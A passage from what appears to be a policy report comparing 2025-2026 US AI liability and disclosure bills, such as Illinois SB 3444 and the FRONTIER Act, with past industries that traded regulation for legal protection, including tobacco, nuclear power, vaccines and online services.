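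Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It would have required large frontier developers to publish a safety plan, hire an auditor every year and report serious incidents within 15 days. It would also have required plans and incident reports from companies that run popular chatbots likely to attract children. The maximum penalty would have been $1 million per violation for a large frontier developer and $50,000 for a chatbot provider.

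The text of SB 3261 let the attorney general seek penalties for violations of the bill's own rules. It gave families no new right to sue but left their existing rights in place, so a family could still have brought an ordinary negligence or product liability claim. Munis described the bill more broadly, reporting that it would make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe distress.

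But SB 3261 also prohibited large developers from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, in addition to requiring disclosure. Anthropic was therefore supporting a ban on some releases two months before it published its own federal framework, although the company would have been the first to judge whether a risk was unreasonable.

SB 3444 never came close to passing. Cunningham told Politico in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief, PPC Land reported. The Senate set four deadlines for the bill, then sent it back to its Assignments Committee on May 22 with no committee vote on record, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). In July, Illinois enacted SB 315, which does not include that relief. Illinois legislators therefore passed a disclosure law without giving OpenAI legal protection in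 exchange.

### Other bills on AI liability

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a similar exchange for everyday errors in June 2025. Her RISE Act covered AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use to serve clients. A developer would have been immune from lawsuits over a tool's errors if it published a description of the model and its design specifications, and told professionals about the tool's known limitations and failures. The developer would have had 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering an important new failure. Reckless or deliberate misconduct would have ended the immunity.

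The RISE Act would have left a professional's client with someone else to sue. If a doctor relied on a faulty AI diagnosis, the patient could still sue the doctor for malpractice, and the doctor would normally have insurance. SB 3444 would have applied far less often but would have been more likely to leave victims with nothing. If a model helped terrorists start an epidemic, for example, the victims could sue the terrorists, who would almost certainly be unable to pay. The RISE Act would not have affected the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, because those teenagers used the chatbot directly rather than through a professional.

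California's SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, resembled Ball's plan for private regulators. Under an early version of the bill in 2025, the state attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer could have used a model's certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill would have required more of a developer than publishing documents, because the certifier would have judged its safety measures. But the defence covered ordinary injuries as well as catastrophes, so a lenient certifier could have left more claimants without damages than SB 3444 would. California did not pass the bill in 2025.

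The AI LEAD Act would have moved the law in the opposite direction. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would have treated AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people, the U.S. attorney general, and state attorneys general sue over dangerous designs and missing warnings. Companies would have had less power to escape liability through their terms of use, and states could have kept stronger protections.

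| Bill | What a developer had to do | Effect on lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 (Illinois, 2026) | Publish a protocol and a report, and follow the protocol before release | No liability for critical harms, unless the developer acted intentionally or recklessly |
| RISE Act (Congress, 2025) | Publish model documents and warn professionals of known failures | No liability for errors in professionals' work for clients, with similar exceptions |
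| SB 813 (California, early 2025 version) | Get a model certified by a licensed private body | A certificate became a defence against injury and property claims |
| AI LEAD Act (Congress, 2025) | Make its AI system reasonably safe and warn of dangers | A new federal right to sue over defective AI systems |

Congress passed neither federal bill. None of the six companies is known to have endorsed the AI LEAD Act, the only one of the four bills that would have made it easier for victims to recover damages.

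### Preemption in the two House proposals

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill that kept most of the draft's rules for frontier developers. The two proposals would displace different state laws.

The draft's three-year ban covers state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, expects courts interpreting that phrase to consider a law's practical effect as well as its wording. If a company could obey a state law on chatbots only by changing how it trains its models, a court might treat the law as regulating development. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly displace a California law on training data and a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual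 abuse material. It might also displace several states' rules on chatbots for children.

Bullock was more worried about laws that states had not yet written. He expected the dangers of AI to grow, and the draft would have stopped states from responding to many of them until 2029. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. The draft would have protected companies from rules that nobody had yet proposed. That protection may be worth more to them than relief from existing state laws, which cost them little.

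The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose information about catastrophic risk, submit to outside audits of how they manage it, or report safety incidents. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the act is meant to displace. States could still pass laws to protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases.

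| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Laws specifically regulating AI development | New duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
| How long | Three years | No end date |
| Ordinary negligence claims | Expressly preserved | Probably preserved, but not named |
| A new state law making AI developers strictly liable | Uncertain | Probably allowed |

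The FRONTIER Act is a poor example of a mild law that protects companies from strict ones. It would replace the state disclosure laws with similar duties and add fines of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. The largest developers would also have to pay a licensed outside body to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development or use, and a company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day. None of the three state laws gives an official this power.

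The sponsors also have a public-interest argument for uniform rules. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, contrasted its uniform standards with "a fifty-state patchwork" in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Bullock adds that the Commerce Department has far more capacity than any state to write and enforce technical rules. He opposed the June draft because of its broad preemption, but said it would be reasonable to replace state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports with strong federal versions, which is close to what the FRONTIER Act would do.

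### Whether injured people could still sue

The June draft would have left ordinary injury lawsuits in place. Its official summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, lists common-law remedies among the things it would not preempt, along with general laws and laws on how people use AI. Negligence and most product liability claims are common-law claims. The draft was less clear about whether it would preempt new state statutes. If a state made AI developers strictly liable for harm, a developer could argue that the statute specifically regulated development and was not a common-law remedy.

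The FRONTIER Act does not mention common-law claims. It preserves "generally applicable" state laws that do not target AI developers, and negligence law fits that description because it applies to everyone. The victims in the hospital example could therefore still bring their negligence claims. The family of a teenager who died after talking to a chatbot could almost certainly still sue too, because their claim would not involve catastrophic risk and the bill separately protects state laws on harm to minors.

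The bill would be more likely to block a claim that a developer failed to warn the public about a catastrophic risk. The developer could argue that such a claim amounts to a state duty to disclose information about that risk, which the bill forbids. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a federal ban on certain state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked negligence and strict liability claims. But the victim would have a good response, because the bill has an exception for generally applicable laws and the medical device statute did not. Congress could settle the question by restoring the June draft's reference to common-law remedies.

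The bill's only immunity protects the licensed bodies that assess models, not developers. After a catastrophe, victims could sue the assessor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Victims could still sue the developer, though it would probably show the jury any favourable assessment as evidence that it had taken reasonable care.

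The FRONTIER Act also has no severability clause, which would state whether the rest of the law should survive if courts strike down one part. Courts usually keep the remaining parts if they can work alone. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they moderate certain kinds of content. If courts struck down the FRONTIER Act's disclosure duties on similar grounds, the ban on state disclosure laws might remain, and companies would have neither federal nor state disclosure duties. An ordinary severability clause could make this more likely by confirming that the ban survives. To prevent it, Congress would have to specify that the ban ends when the federal duties end.

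LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committees over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

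### How a mild rule might prevent a strict one

In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue that weak rules can be as harmful as none. They work at the AI Now Institute, which campaigns for stronger regulation, and were responding to Amodei's call for a federal transparency standard. They feared that Congress would require basic disclosures, bar states from going further and let companies carry on as before.

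Brennan and colleagues cite facial recognition as a precedent. In 2019, when campaigners were demanding bans on police use of the technology, several technology companies began to say they supported regulation. Washington State then passed a law that Microsoft backed. Brennan and colleagues describe it as a set of optional audits and consultations that was much weaker than a ban, but it also required police to get a warrant for most continuous surveillance. It is also unclear whether legislators would have passed a ban if Microsoft had opposed the weaker law.

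*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of how companies can forestall regulation. Companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to pay the cost of organising and lobbying for a compulsory limit. If the companies have already cut enough, a stricter limit is no longer worth that cost, so consumers don't lobby for one.

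In a simplified version, campaigners always win if they pay for a campaign. A strict law is worth S to them, the companies' voluntary measures are worth V, and a campaign costs K. They will campaign only if S − V is greater than K. If S is $50 million and K is $10 million, the companies have to offer measures worth at least $40 million to prevent a campaign. If organising is harder and K is $30 million, measures worth $20 million are enough, so the people who are hardest to organise get the least.

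The three economists tested the idea with American data on toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups to measure how likely each state was to regulate, and found that companies reduced their emissions more where regulation was more likely. This fits the model, though states with many conservationists may differ from others in ways that also affect emissions.

In the model, forestalling regulation can benefit everyone under some conditions, because companies avoid a stricter rule and campaigners get much of what they wanted without the expense of a fight. But that depends on campaigners knowing what the voluntary measures are worth. An AI safety framework is hard for outsiders to judge, so they may overestimate its value and stop campaigning too early. The victims of a future catastrophe cannot organise, because nobody yet knows who they will be.

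Unlike cutting pollution, disclosure can also make campaigning cheaper, because the company's own reports supply the evidence. If disclosure reduced the cost of a campaign, K, from $30 million to $10 million, the companies would have to offer measures worth $40 million instead of $20 million to prevent one. A disclosure law that revealed alarming incidents could therefore lead to stricter laws.

Recent events fit this second possibility better. After California passed its disclosure law, SB 53, New York and Illinois enacted stricter ones, and members of Congress introduced a bill that would create a power to suspend models. SB 53 did not end the demand for regulation, but it may have weakened that demand, since none of the three states has revived the duty of care in SB 1047.

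### When supporting a mild rule pays

Suppose a mild rule would cost a company $20 million a year, and a strict rule would cost it $700 million a year, the expected liability of the hypothetical $20 billion company. Suppose also that passing the mild rule lowers the strict rule's chance of passing from 30% to 20%. The company's expected saving is 10% of $700 million, or $70 million a year, which leaves it $50 million a year better off after paying for the mild rule.

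In general, a mild rule pays for itself if it costs less than the strict rule's cost multiplied by the fall in the strict rule's chance of passing. Here, the company breaks even if that chance falls by just under three percentage points.

| Chance of the strict rule passing with the mild rule in force | Expected saving | Net gain after the $20 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $70 million | $50 million |
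| 28% | $14 million | −$6 million |
| 30% (no effect) | $0 | −$20 million |
| 35% | −$35 million | −$55 million |

Supporting a disclosure law could be profitable even if the law only slightly reduces the chance of a stricter one. But nobody can measure that change in probability, and disclosure might raise the chance of a strict rule instead. If legislators would have passed the disclosure law anyway, the company pays the $20 million either way, and its support gains it only goodwill.

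A company that sincerely favoured disclosure would face the same costs and savings, so the calculation cannot reveal why any company supported it.

### Safety promises as evidence in court

Without a safe harbor, a company's published safety promises can help claimants, just as its admissions about an incident can. American courts often admit a company's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care required, although breaking such a rule does not usually prove negligence by itself. Suppose the developer in the hospital example had published a promise to review, within 24 hours, repeated requests for help with attacks. The patient's family could show the jury that promise and two weeks of unreviewed conversations. Without the promise, they would probably need an expert witness to explain what a careful developer does.

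This effect could cancel much of the gain from a mild rule. Suppose the company already faces $500 million a year in claims under existing law, and 20% of them succeed, so it pays $100 million. If its published promises raise the success rate to 25%, it pays $125 million. The extra $25 million halves the $50 million gain. If the success rate rises to 30%, the gain disappears.

A company might therefore want a safe harbor along with a disclosure law. Under SB 3444, a developer's protocol would have protected it from liability after a catastrophe, though the protocol could still be used against it after an ordinary injury. Victims of a catastrophe could have overcome that protection by proving that the developer had ignored the protocol before releasing the model.

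A company can also protect itself by promising very little. Bullock describes xAI's published framework as cursory and general, but thinks it satisfies California's law. A vague framework gives the public little information, and it gives victims little to use in court because it contains few specific promises that the company could break. The FRONTIER Act would make it harder to publish vague safety frameworks, because the Commerce Department would have to set minimum requirements for them.

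## Did earlier industries accept regulation in exchange for legal protection?

Some did, but the terms varied widely. Cigarette makers sought a mild federal warning label and decades later used the law requiring it to defeat some lawsuits. Nuclear and vaccine companies openly asked for limits on liability, and Congress granted them along with a way to compensate victims. Online services got broad protection and accepted few duties in return. Some companies also backed climate rules that would have raised their own costs.

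### The cigarette warning of 1965

In the early 1960s, cigarette makers won nearly every lawsuit that smokers took to judgment. They relied on assumption of risk, the rule that someone who knowingly accepts a danger cannot recover damages for it. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote in an internal memo that this defence would succeed in future cases if the companies issued a warning. He suggested a mild one about "excessive use" and "susceptible persons", but evidently expected his colleagues to dislike the idea, since he added that he had no wish to be tarred and feathered (PBS Frontline, *Addison Yeaman Memo*).

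In January 1964 a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking was a serious health hazard. Less than three weeks later George Weissman, the president of Philip Morris, proposed that the industry seek "a mild federal labeling act" to block state efforts to require warnings (SourceWatch's *Countering the 1964 U.S. Surgeon General's Report on Smoking*). *Assumption of Risk and the Role of Health Warnings Labels* (2020), a review of formerly secret business records, found that within days of the report the companies were planning to use warnings as a defence in court. According to these records, the companies wanted both to avoid stricter rules and to win lawsuits.

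The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already issued a stricter rule, which would have made every pack and advertisement disclose that smoking could cause death from cancer. Several states were also acting. In July 1965 Congress instead required packs to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette smoking may be hazardous to your health". It also barred federal and state bodies from requiring any other health statement on packs, or any health statement in advertisements.

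The advertising provisions expired in 1969, and Congress then strengthened the warning label and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. It also barred state law from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on cigarette advertising or promotion. The Senate's version would have overridden only a "State statute or regulation". A committee of both houses changed this to "State law", a phrase that can include the rules judges make in injury cases.

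### What the label law did to lawsuits

Rose Cipollone, who had smoked since 1942, sued three cigarette makers in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year. A jury found that one of them, Liggett, should have warned smokers before 1966. But the jury held her 80% responsible because she had knowingly taken the risk, so her estate received nothing. It awarded her husband $400,000 because Liggett had broken express promises about its cigarettes. An appeals court ordered a new trial on several issues, and the case then went to the Supreme Court.

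In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the 1965 law displaced only rules requiring particular warnings and did not bar claims for damages. The 1969 law went further, barring some types of damages claims but not others.

| What the claimant alleged | Could the claim proceed under the 1969 law? |
|---|---|
| Later advertising should have carried more or clearer warnings | No |
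| Advertising played down the official warning | No |
| The company broke an express promise about its cigarettes | Yes |
| The company lied about important facts | Yes |
| The companies conspired to mislead the public | Yes |
| The company could have used a safer design | Yes, as the companies conceded |

Only four of the nine justices took this middle position on the 1969 law. Three thought the law barred no damages claims, and two thought it barred all of Cipollone's claims.

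The opinion also noted that cigarette makers had fought injury lawsuits since the 1950s but had apparently never before used the 1965 clause as a defence. They therefore probably did not expect the clause to protect them from lawsuits when Congress passed it. The memos more strongly suggest that they wanted the warning itself, because it would help them blame the smoker. A clause about uniform rules in an AI disclosure law could likewise block injury claims many years later, even if nobody bargained for that result.

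Cipollone's family dropped the case after the ruling, and the companies paid nothing. But the label laws did not protect the industry permanently. According to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*, a case that began in Minnesota in 1994 made millions of pages of internal documents public. In 1998 the four largest companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years (*Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*). The states had sued over the cost of treating smokers, a claim the label laws did not block.

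Congress handled snuff and chewing tobacco differently. By January 1986, 26 states had passed laws requiring warnings on these products, according to *Origins in the USA in the 1980s of the warning*, and the makers negotiated a federal warning to replace the state ones. The resulting law replaced the state labels but expressly preserved liability under state statutes and court-made law (U.S. Code 2001). Companies can therefore get a uniform disclosure rule without any protection from lawsuits.

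### Why Philip Morris asked for regulation

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes. Philip Morris and other companies sued and won in the Supreme Court in March 2000. By then Philip Morris had decided to seek FDA regulation. *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) investigates why, using records that the tobacco companies had to release after the 1998 settlement. The search found more than 18,000 documents, about 3,000 of them relevant.

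In these documents, Philip Morris's main motive for supporting FDA regulation was to improve its reputation. In 1997 and 1998, its polls found that almost half of Americans viewed it unfavourably. In a poll from March 2001, that share fell from 50% to 35% when people learned that the company supported FDA regulation. The same month, Steve Parrish, a senior vice president, told the board that regulation was part of a plan to make the public see Philip Morris as a normal, legitimate company. The company also thought some regulation was inevitable and expected milder terms from the Republican Congress of 2001 than from a later Democratic one.

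In public, Philip Morris stressed the value of stable and predictable rules. It had tested possible explanations for its position on twelve focus groups, whose members found business reasons more believable than moral ones. So a company that openly admits to self-interest may have chosen that message partly because people will believe it.

Protection from lawsuits also mattered to Philip Morris. One of its main conditions, which its published policy paper left out, was that any new law keep the 1965 preemption clause as later amended. A Senate draft in early 2000 would have repealed the clause, and the company's chief lobbyist, John Scruggs, told colleagues he had warned Senate staff that the company would do everything in its power to kill any such bill. This is strong evidence that Philip Morris wanted to keep its existing protection, but it does not show that the company sought regulation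 to gain more. McDaniel and Malone suggest, mostly by inference, that a better image might also sway jurors, and point out that the company cited its support for regulation when defending itself against a federal racketeering lawsuit.

The documents have gaps. Few date from 2003 and none from 2004, when the company endorsed a broader bill than those it had preferred earlier, with support from several health groups. The companies could also withhold confidential exchanges with their lawyers, where they were most likely to discuss lawsuits frankly.

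A company's public position can be misleading. In 2001 Parrish told the *Washington Post* that Philip Morris had significant problems with a House bill by Tom Davis, a Virginia Republican, and did not back it. Yet the company's public relations firm appears to have written talking points and a draft newspaper article for Davis to use in promoting the bill. A company lawyer told one member of Congress that opposition from other tobacco companies was useful because it kept the effort from looking pro-tobacco. Disagreement within an industry is therefore poor evidence that a bill is strict.

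In *Thank You for Regulating*, Barker (2009) saw Philip Morris's support for FDA regulation as an example of regulatory capture and urged Congress not to regulate tobacco until it could pass a law without heavy influence from the industry. Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco later that year, with the company's support. The law lets the agency set product standards but not ban cigarettes or require manufacturers to remove all the nicotine. It also stops states from setting their own product standards. *Compromise or Capitulation?* criticised this restriction as a way to block stronger local policies.

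But the law gave the company no new protection from injury claims. The U.S. Code's *Preservation of State and local authority* (2024) provides that nothing in the tobacco subchapter affects liability under any state's product liability law. Congress kept most of the older limit on state advertising rules, so Philip Morris retained the protection it had insisted on.

Philip Morris supported FDA regulation but opposed some rules. In 2001 it opposed graphic pictures of disease on cigarette packs. In December 2024 it sued the FDA over a rule requiring graphic warnings, and a federal judge in Georgia struck the rule down on procedural grounds, Law360 reported. By April 2026 the company was defending that decision on appeal, according to Law360's *Philip Morris USA Inc., et al v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*.

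### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, under licences from the Atomic Energy Commission. The companies also wanted a limit on their liability. According to Multinational Monitor (1986), a General Electric representative said the company would leave the industry and stop work on the Dresden reactor in Illinois unless Congress passed such a limit. A 1957 commission report estimated that a large accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. Insurers were offering $60 million of cover per reactor.

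Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large reactor bought the available insurance and the government promised up to $500 million more. The Act capped total liability to victims at the combined $560 million, which was 8% of the estimated property damage. The congressional aide who proposed the $500 million, which was not an estimate of likely harm, later called it a compromise between companies that wanted unlimited government cover and legislators who wanted none.

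Congress has since moved most of the cost from taxpayers to the industry. Each large reactor has its own insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, the owners of all large reactors must contribute. Together these sources would now provide about $16 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the liability limit changes with the number of reactors, the insurance available and inflation, and Congress must approve any payment above it. After the most serious accidents, companies must give up their main legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

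No American accident has come near the limit. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

The companies' motive is clear because they stated it at public hearings. It is harder to know whether they would really have left, since threatening to leave is also a way to bargain. Victims could also gain from the arrangement. A serious accident might destroy a utility's most valuable asset just as the claims arrived, leaving it unable to pay them, which is an extreme form of the judgment-proof problem. By the 1980s some public interest groups supported the act because a shared fund could pay victims more than a single bankrupt utility could.

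### Vaccines and the 1986 compensation law

In the early 1980s, parents sued over brain damage that they attributed to the whooping cough component of a common childhood vaccine. Two of the vaccine's three American makers left the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its yearly sales, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Manufacturers wanted relief from lawsuits, health officials feared shortages, and some parents wanted compensation without years in court.

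The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a federal compensation programme funded by a tax on vaccines, now 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents. An injured person must apply to the programme before suing the manufacturer but does not have to show fault. If the injury is on an official list and began within a set time after the dose, the programme normally presumes that the vaccine caused it. The programme has paid out more than $5 billion.

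Someone who rejects the programme's decision can still sue over a manufacturing fault and, in some circumstances, a poor warning, but the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz* that the act bars claims over a vaccine's design. The act added duties to keep records and report injuries to the existing requirement that the FDA license every vaccine.

Manufacturers stated their motive openly, as nuclear companies had. Their departures are better evidence than General Electric's threat, because the manufacturers gave up sales before Congress had promised them anything. They may also have left for other business reasons, such as low profits.

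### Online services and Section 230

In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it moderated its message boards. A service that moderated nothing might have been safer. Online services wanted Congress to reverse this result, as did Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wanted to encourage moderation. Cox and Wyden's proposal became Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else posts.

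Courts soon applied Section 230's protection to negligence claims, even when a victim had told the company about a harmful post. The victim can sue the person who wrote the post, if that person can be found. Section 230 created no compensation fund and required no licence, safety plan or audit. Its main exceptions cover federal crimes, intellectual property and, since 2018, some claims over sex trafficking.

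The same statute banned sending indecent material to minors online. The Supreme Court struck down most of that ban in 1997, but Section 230 survived. Cox and Wyden had proposed Section 230 as an alternative to the ban, although the outcome looks like a trade in which the companies kept the legal protection and escaped most of the restriction. The public record shows more about the sponsors' aims than about the companies' private ones.

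### Companies that supported costly climate rules

In June 2009 the House passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions and make companies hold tradable permits for what they emitted. Alcoa, an aluminium producer, was among its most vocal supporters, although energy makes up about a fifth of the cost of producing aluminium. Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, explains this by comparing Alcoa with an American rival, Noranda. Alcoa had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power that covered nearly 70% of its smelting. Noranda, which bought its electricity from a utility that burned almost only coal, lobbied against the bill and threatened to move to Mexico.

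A company can also discover such an advantage after a rule takes effect. Xcel Energy opposed a renewable energy requirement that Colorado voters approved in 2004. It then found that the rule hurt competitors with older gas plants much more than it hurt Xcel, and in 2007 it joined a campaign for a stricter requirement.

Kennard also tested this explanation statistically. Companies whose competitors faced high costs were significantly more likely to lobby for the 2009 bill, which later stalled in the Senate. She had to estimate those costs from companies' locations, so the result fits a competitive motive but cannot show what any executive was thinking.

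Some companies support a rule because they expect to face one anyway. In *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, Meckling (2015) explains companies' strategies by whether a rule would help or hurt them and how much pressure for regulation they perceive. A company that would lose from a rule has reason to oppose it while it seems unlikely. Once regulation looks inevitable, the company may do better to hedge by accepting the principle and bargaining over the details. Pressure can also come from other companies. *Breaking Ranks* describes how members of a business coalition may adopt "strategic opposition" to an environmental policy because of their relations with the rest of the group.

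None of this involved protection from lawsuits, but a later climate proposal did. In 2017 the Climate Leadership Council, whose founding corporate members included BP, ExxonMobil and Shell, proposed a carbon tax in exchange for protecting companies from lawsuits over their past emissions. The council dropped the legal protection from its proposal in 2019, and Congress has passed neither the tax nor the protection. In 2021 Greenpeace released an undercover recording of an ExxonMobil lobbyist, who said that a carbon tax would never pass and that supporting it gave the company a talking point. ExxonMobil's chief executive replied that the comments did not represent the company's position.

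### What carries over to AI

Frontier AI shares some features with each of the industries that got legal protection.

| | Cigarettes, 1965 | Nuclear power, 1957 | Vaccines, 1986 | Online services, 1996 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victims | Smokers with cancer | None yet | Children with injuries soon after a dose | People harmed by posts | Some chatbot users; none yet for a catastrophe |
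| Insurable losses | Largely untested, as companies rarely lost | Only a small part | Less and less | The main worry was the number of claims | Ordinary claims in part; catastrophes hardly at all |
| Existing regulator | FTC, for advertising | Atomic Energy Commission, with licensing | FDA, with licensing | None for user posts | State disclosure offices, without licensing |
| Evidence of motive | Internal documents | Public testimony | Public statements and departures | Mostly the sponsors' statements | Mostly public statements |

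A compensation fund like the one for vaccines would be hard to build for chatbot injuries. Doctors can list the conditions that sometimes follow a vaccine and say how soon they appear. Nobody has a similar list for suicides or delusions that follow months of conversation with a chatbot, so a fund would have to investigate causation case by case, much as a court does.

The nuclear arrangement is a closer match for catastrophes. But nearly a hundred large reactors share the cost of a nuclear accident, and there are only a few frontier AI developers. Six developers would have to contribute about $2.7 billion each to match the nuclear fund's $16 billion. To cover a $100 billion catastrophe, each would have to contribute almost $17 billion. Google or Microsoft could pay that, but a smaller developer might not be able to.

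Nuclear and vaccine companies also had to get federal licences for the products covered by their legal protection. SB 3444, the Illinois liability shield that OpenAI backed, required no licence, insurance or compensation fund, so victims would have received less in return than under either older law.

The argument that liability drives companies away has so far been weaker for AI than for vaccines. Vaccine makers stopped selling a product that children needed, while frontier AI developers have kept raising money and releasing models as lawsuits accumulate. The comparison with nuclear power is stronger, because insurers are retreating from AI and private insurance for nuclear power also fell far short of the possible damage.

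The largest difference is that no archive like the cigarette industry's exists for AI companies' lobbying. The cigarette memos of 1963 and 1964 became public only decades later, through lawsuits and leaks. If legislators shield AI developers from lawsuits, they may also make it harder to learn why the developers wanted that protection.

Without such records, a resemblance to an earlier industry is weak evidence of motive. A critic of OpenAI can compare SB 3444 to the cigarette label law, while a defender can compare it to the vaccine law, which helped keep a valuable product on sale. Anthropic has supported disclosure laws that leave liability intact. The 1986 law on snuff and chewing tobacco also did this, but the makers of those products were trying to escape harsher state warnings. Meta's objection to being held responsible for how other people use its models resembles the argument for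 Section 230, whose sponsors had no product to protect.

Tobacco is an especially risky comparison. Cigarettes kill many people who use them exactly as the makers intend, and the industry is unusually well documented because courts exposed its deception. Industries that behaved better left scholars fewer damaging records. Scruggs's message to his colleagues is convincing because he named the clause Philip Morris wanted to keep and said what the company would do to keep it. Nobody has published a comparable message from a frontier AI company.

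## Do large AI companies gain from rules that burden smaller rivals?

A company can profit from a rule that hurts its competitors more than itself. Economists have studied this idea for decades, and Alcoa's support for a costly climate bill fits it. Critics accuse Anthropic of trying to profit this way from AI safety laws. The laws passed so far make that difficult because they exempt small companies from the heaviest duties. A large developer could still gain at the expense of mid-sized companies, or companies that publish their models' weights for anyone to download.

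### Why an industry might want regulation

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out the regulation they get, and that governments run it mainly for the industry's benefit. A government can subsidize companies, fix their prices, and keep out new competitors or substitute products. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let any new airline start on the main national routes since 1938.

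Stigler also examined state weight limits on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. States allowed heavier trucks where farms had more trucks, where roads were better, and where rail freight travelled farther, which made trucks weaker competitors to the railways. The results for farms and rail distances are consistent with pressure from farmers and railways. But good roads withstand heavy trucks better, so part of the pattern may be ordinary public policy.

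Small companies can also benefit when an industry influences regulation. When the US government rationed imported oil, it let the smallest refiners import 11.4% of the oil they processed and larger refiners a smaller percentage. Stigler attributed this to small companies having more influence in politics than in the market. The industry may therefore still have influenced a law that exempts small AI companies.

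Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) helps explain why producers often get the rules they want. Suppose a rule would move $100 million a year from 100 million customers to five companies, and a campaign for it costs $5 million. Each company would gain $20 million a year, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign. Each customer would lose $1 a year, too little to justify spending an afternoon opposing the rule, and customers who do nothing benefit just as much if others defeat it.

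Frontier developers are the kind of small group Olson had in mind. Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts five to ten of them in the United States. But startups are less scattered than customers, because a few venture capital firms own shares in hundreds of them. Those firms also have large stakes and can afford lobbyists. Olson's reasoning therefore implies that customers will lose to the frontier developers, but not that startups will.

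Sam Peltzman, in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), added the voters. In Peltzman's model, a politician sets the price of a product, P, to get as much political support as possible. Support is a function M(P, π), where π is the industry's profit. It falls as the price rises, because customers vote, and it rises with profit, because producers give votes and money. The best price for the politician satisfies:

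M_π × dπ/dP = −M_P

On the left side, M_π is the support gained from one more dollar of profit, and dπ/dP is the extra profit from a slightly higher price. Their product is the support that a price rise wins from producers. The right side is the support that the same rise loses among customers. When the two sides are equal, no price change would make the politician more popular.

A politician who sets prices and cares about customers at all will choose a price below the one that earns producers the most. Suppose people buy 100 − P units at a price of P dollars, and production costs nothing. A monopolist would charge $50 and earn $2,500. At $40 it would earn $2,400, so a 20% price cut would cost it only 4% of its profit. Large AI developers could therefore have shaped a law even if it costs them something, since politicians rarely give an industry everything it wants.

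Peltzman expected producers to gain most from regulation in competitive industries, where profits are already low. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected intense competition among AI models behind the frontier. At the frontier, they saw a tendency towards natural monopoly, because a model costs a lot to train and little to run. Together, these arguments suggest that a large developer would gain most from rules on cheaper, weaker models, which existing laws mostly do not cover.

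### Raising rivals' costs

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how a company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs. In their model, a dominant company competes with many smaller ones. If a rule raises the smaller companies' costs, they sell less, and the market price goes up. The dominant company gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. It can gain without driving anyone out of business or selling at a loss for years to try to do so.

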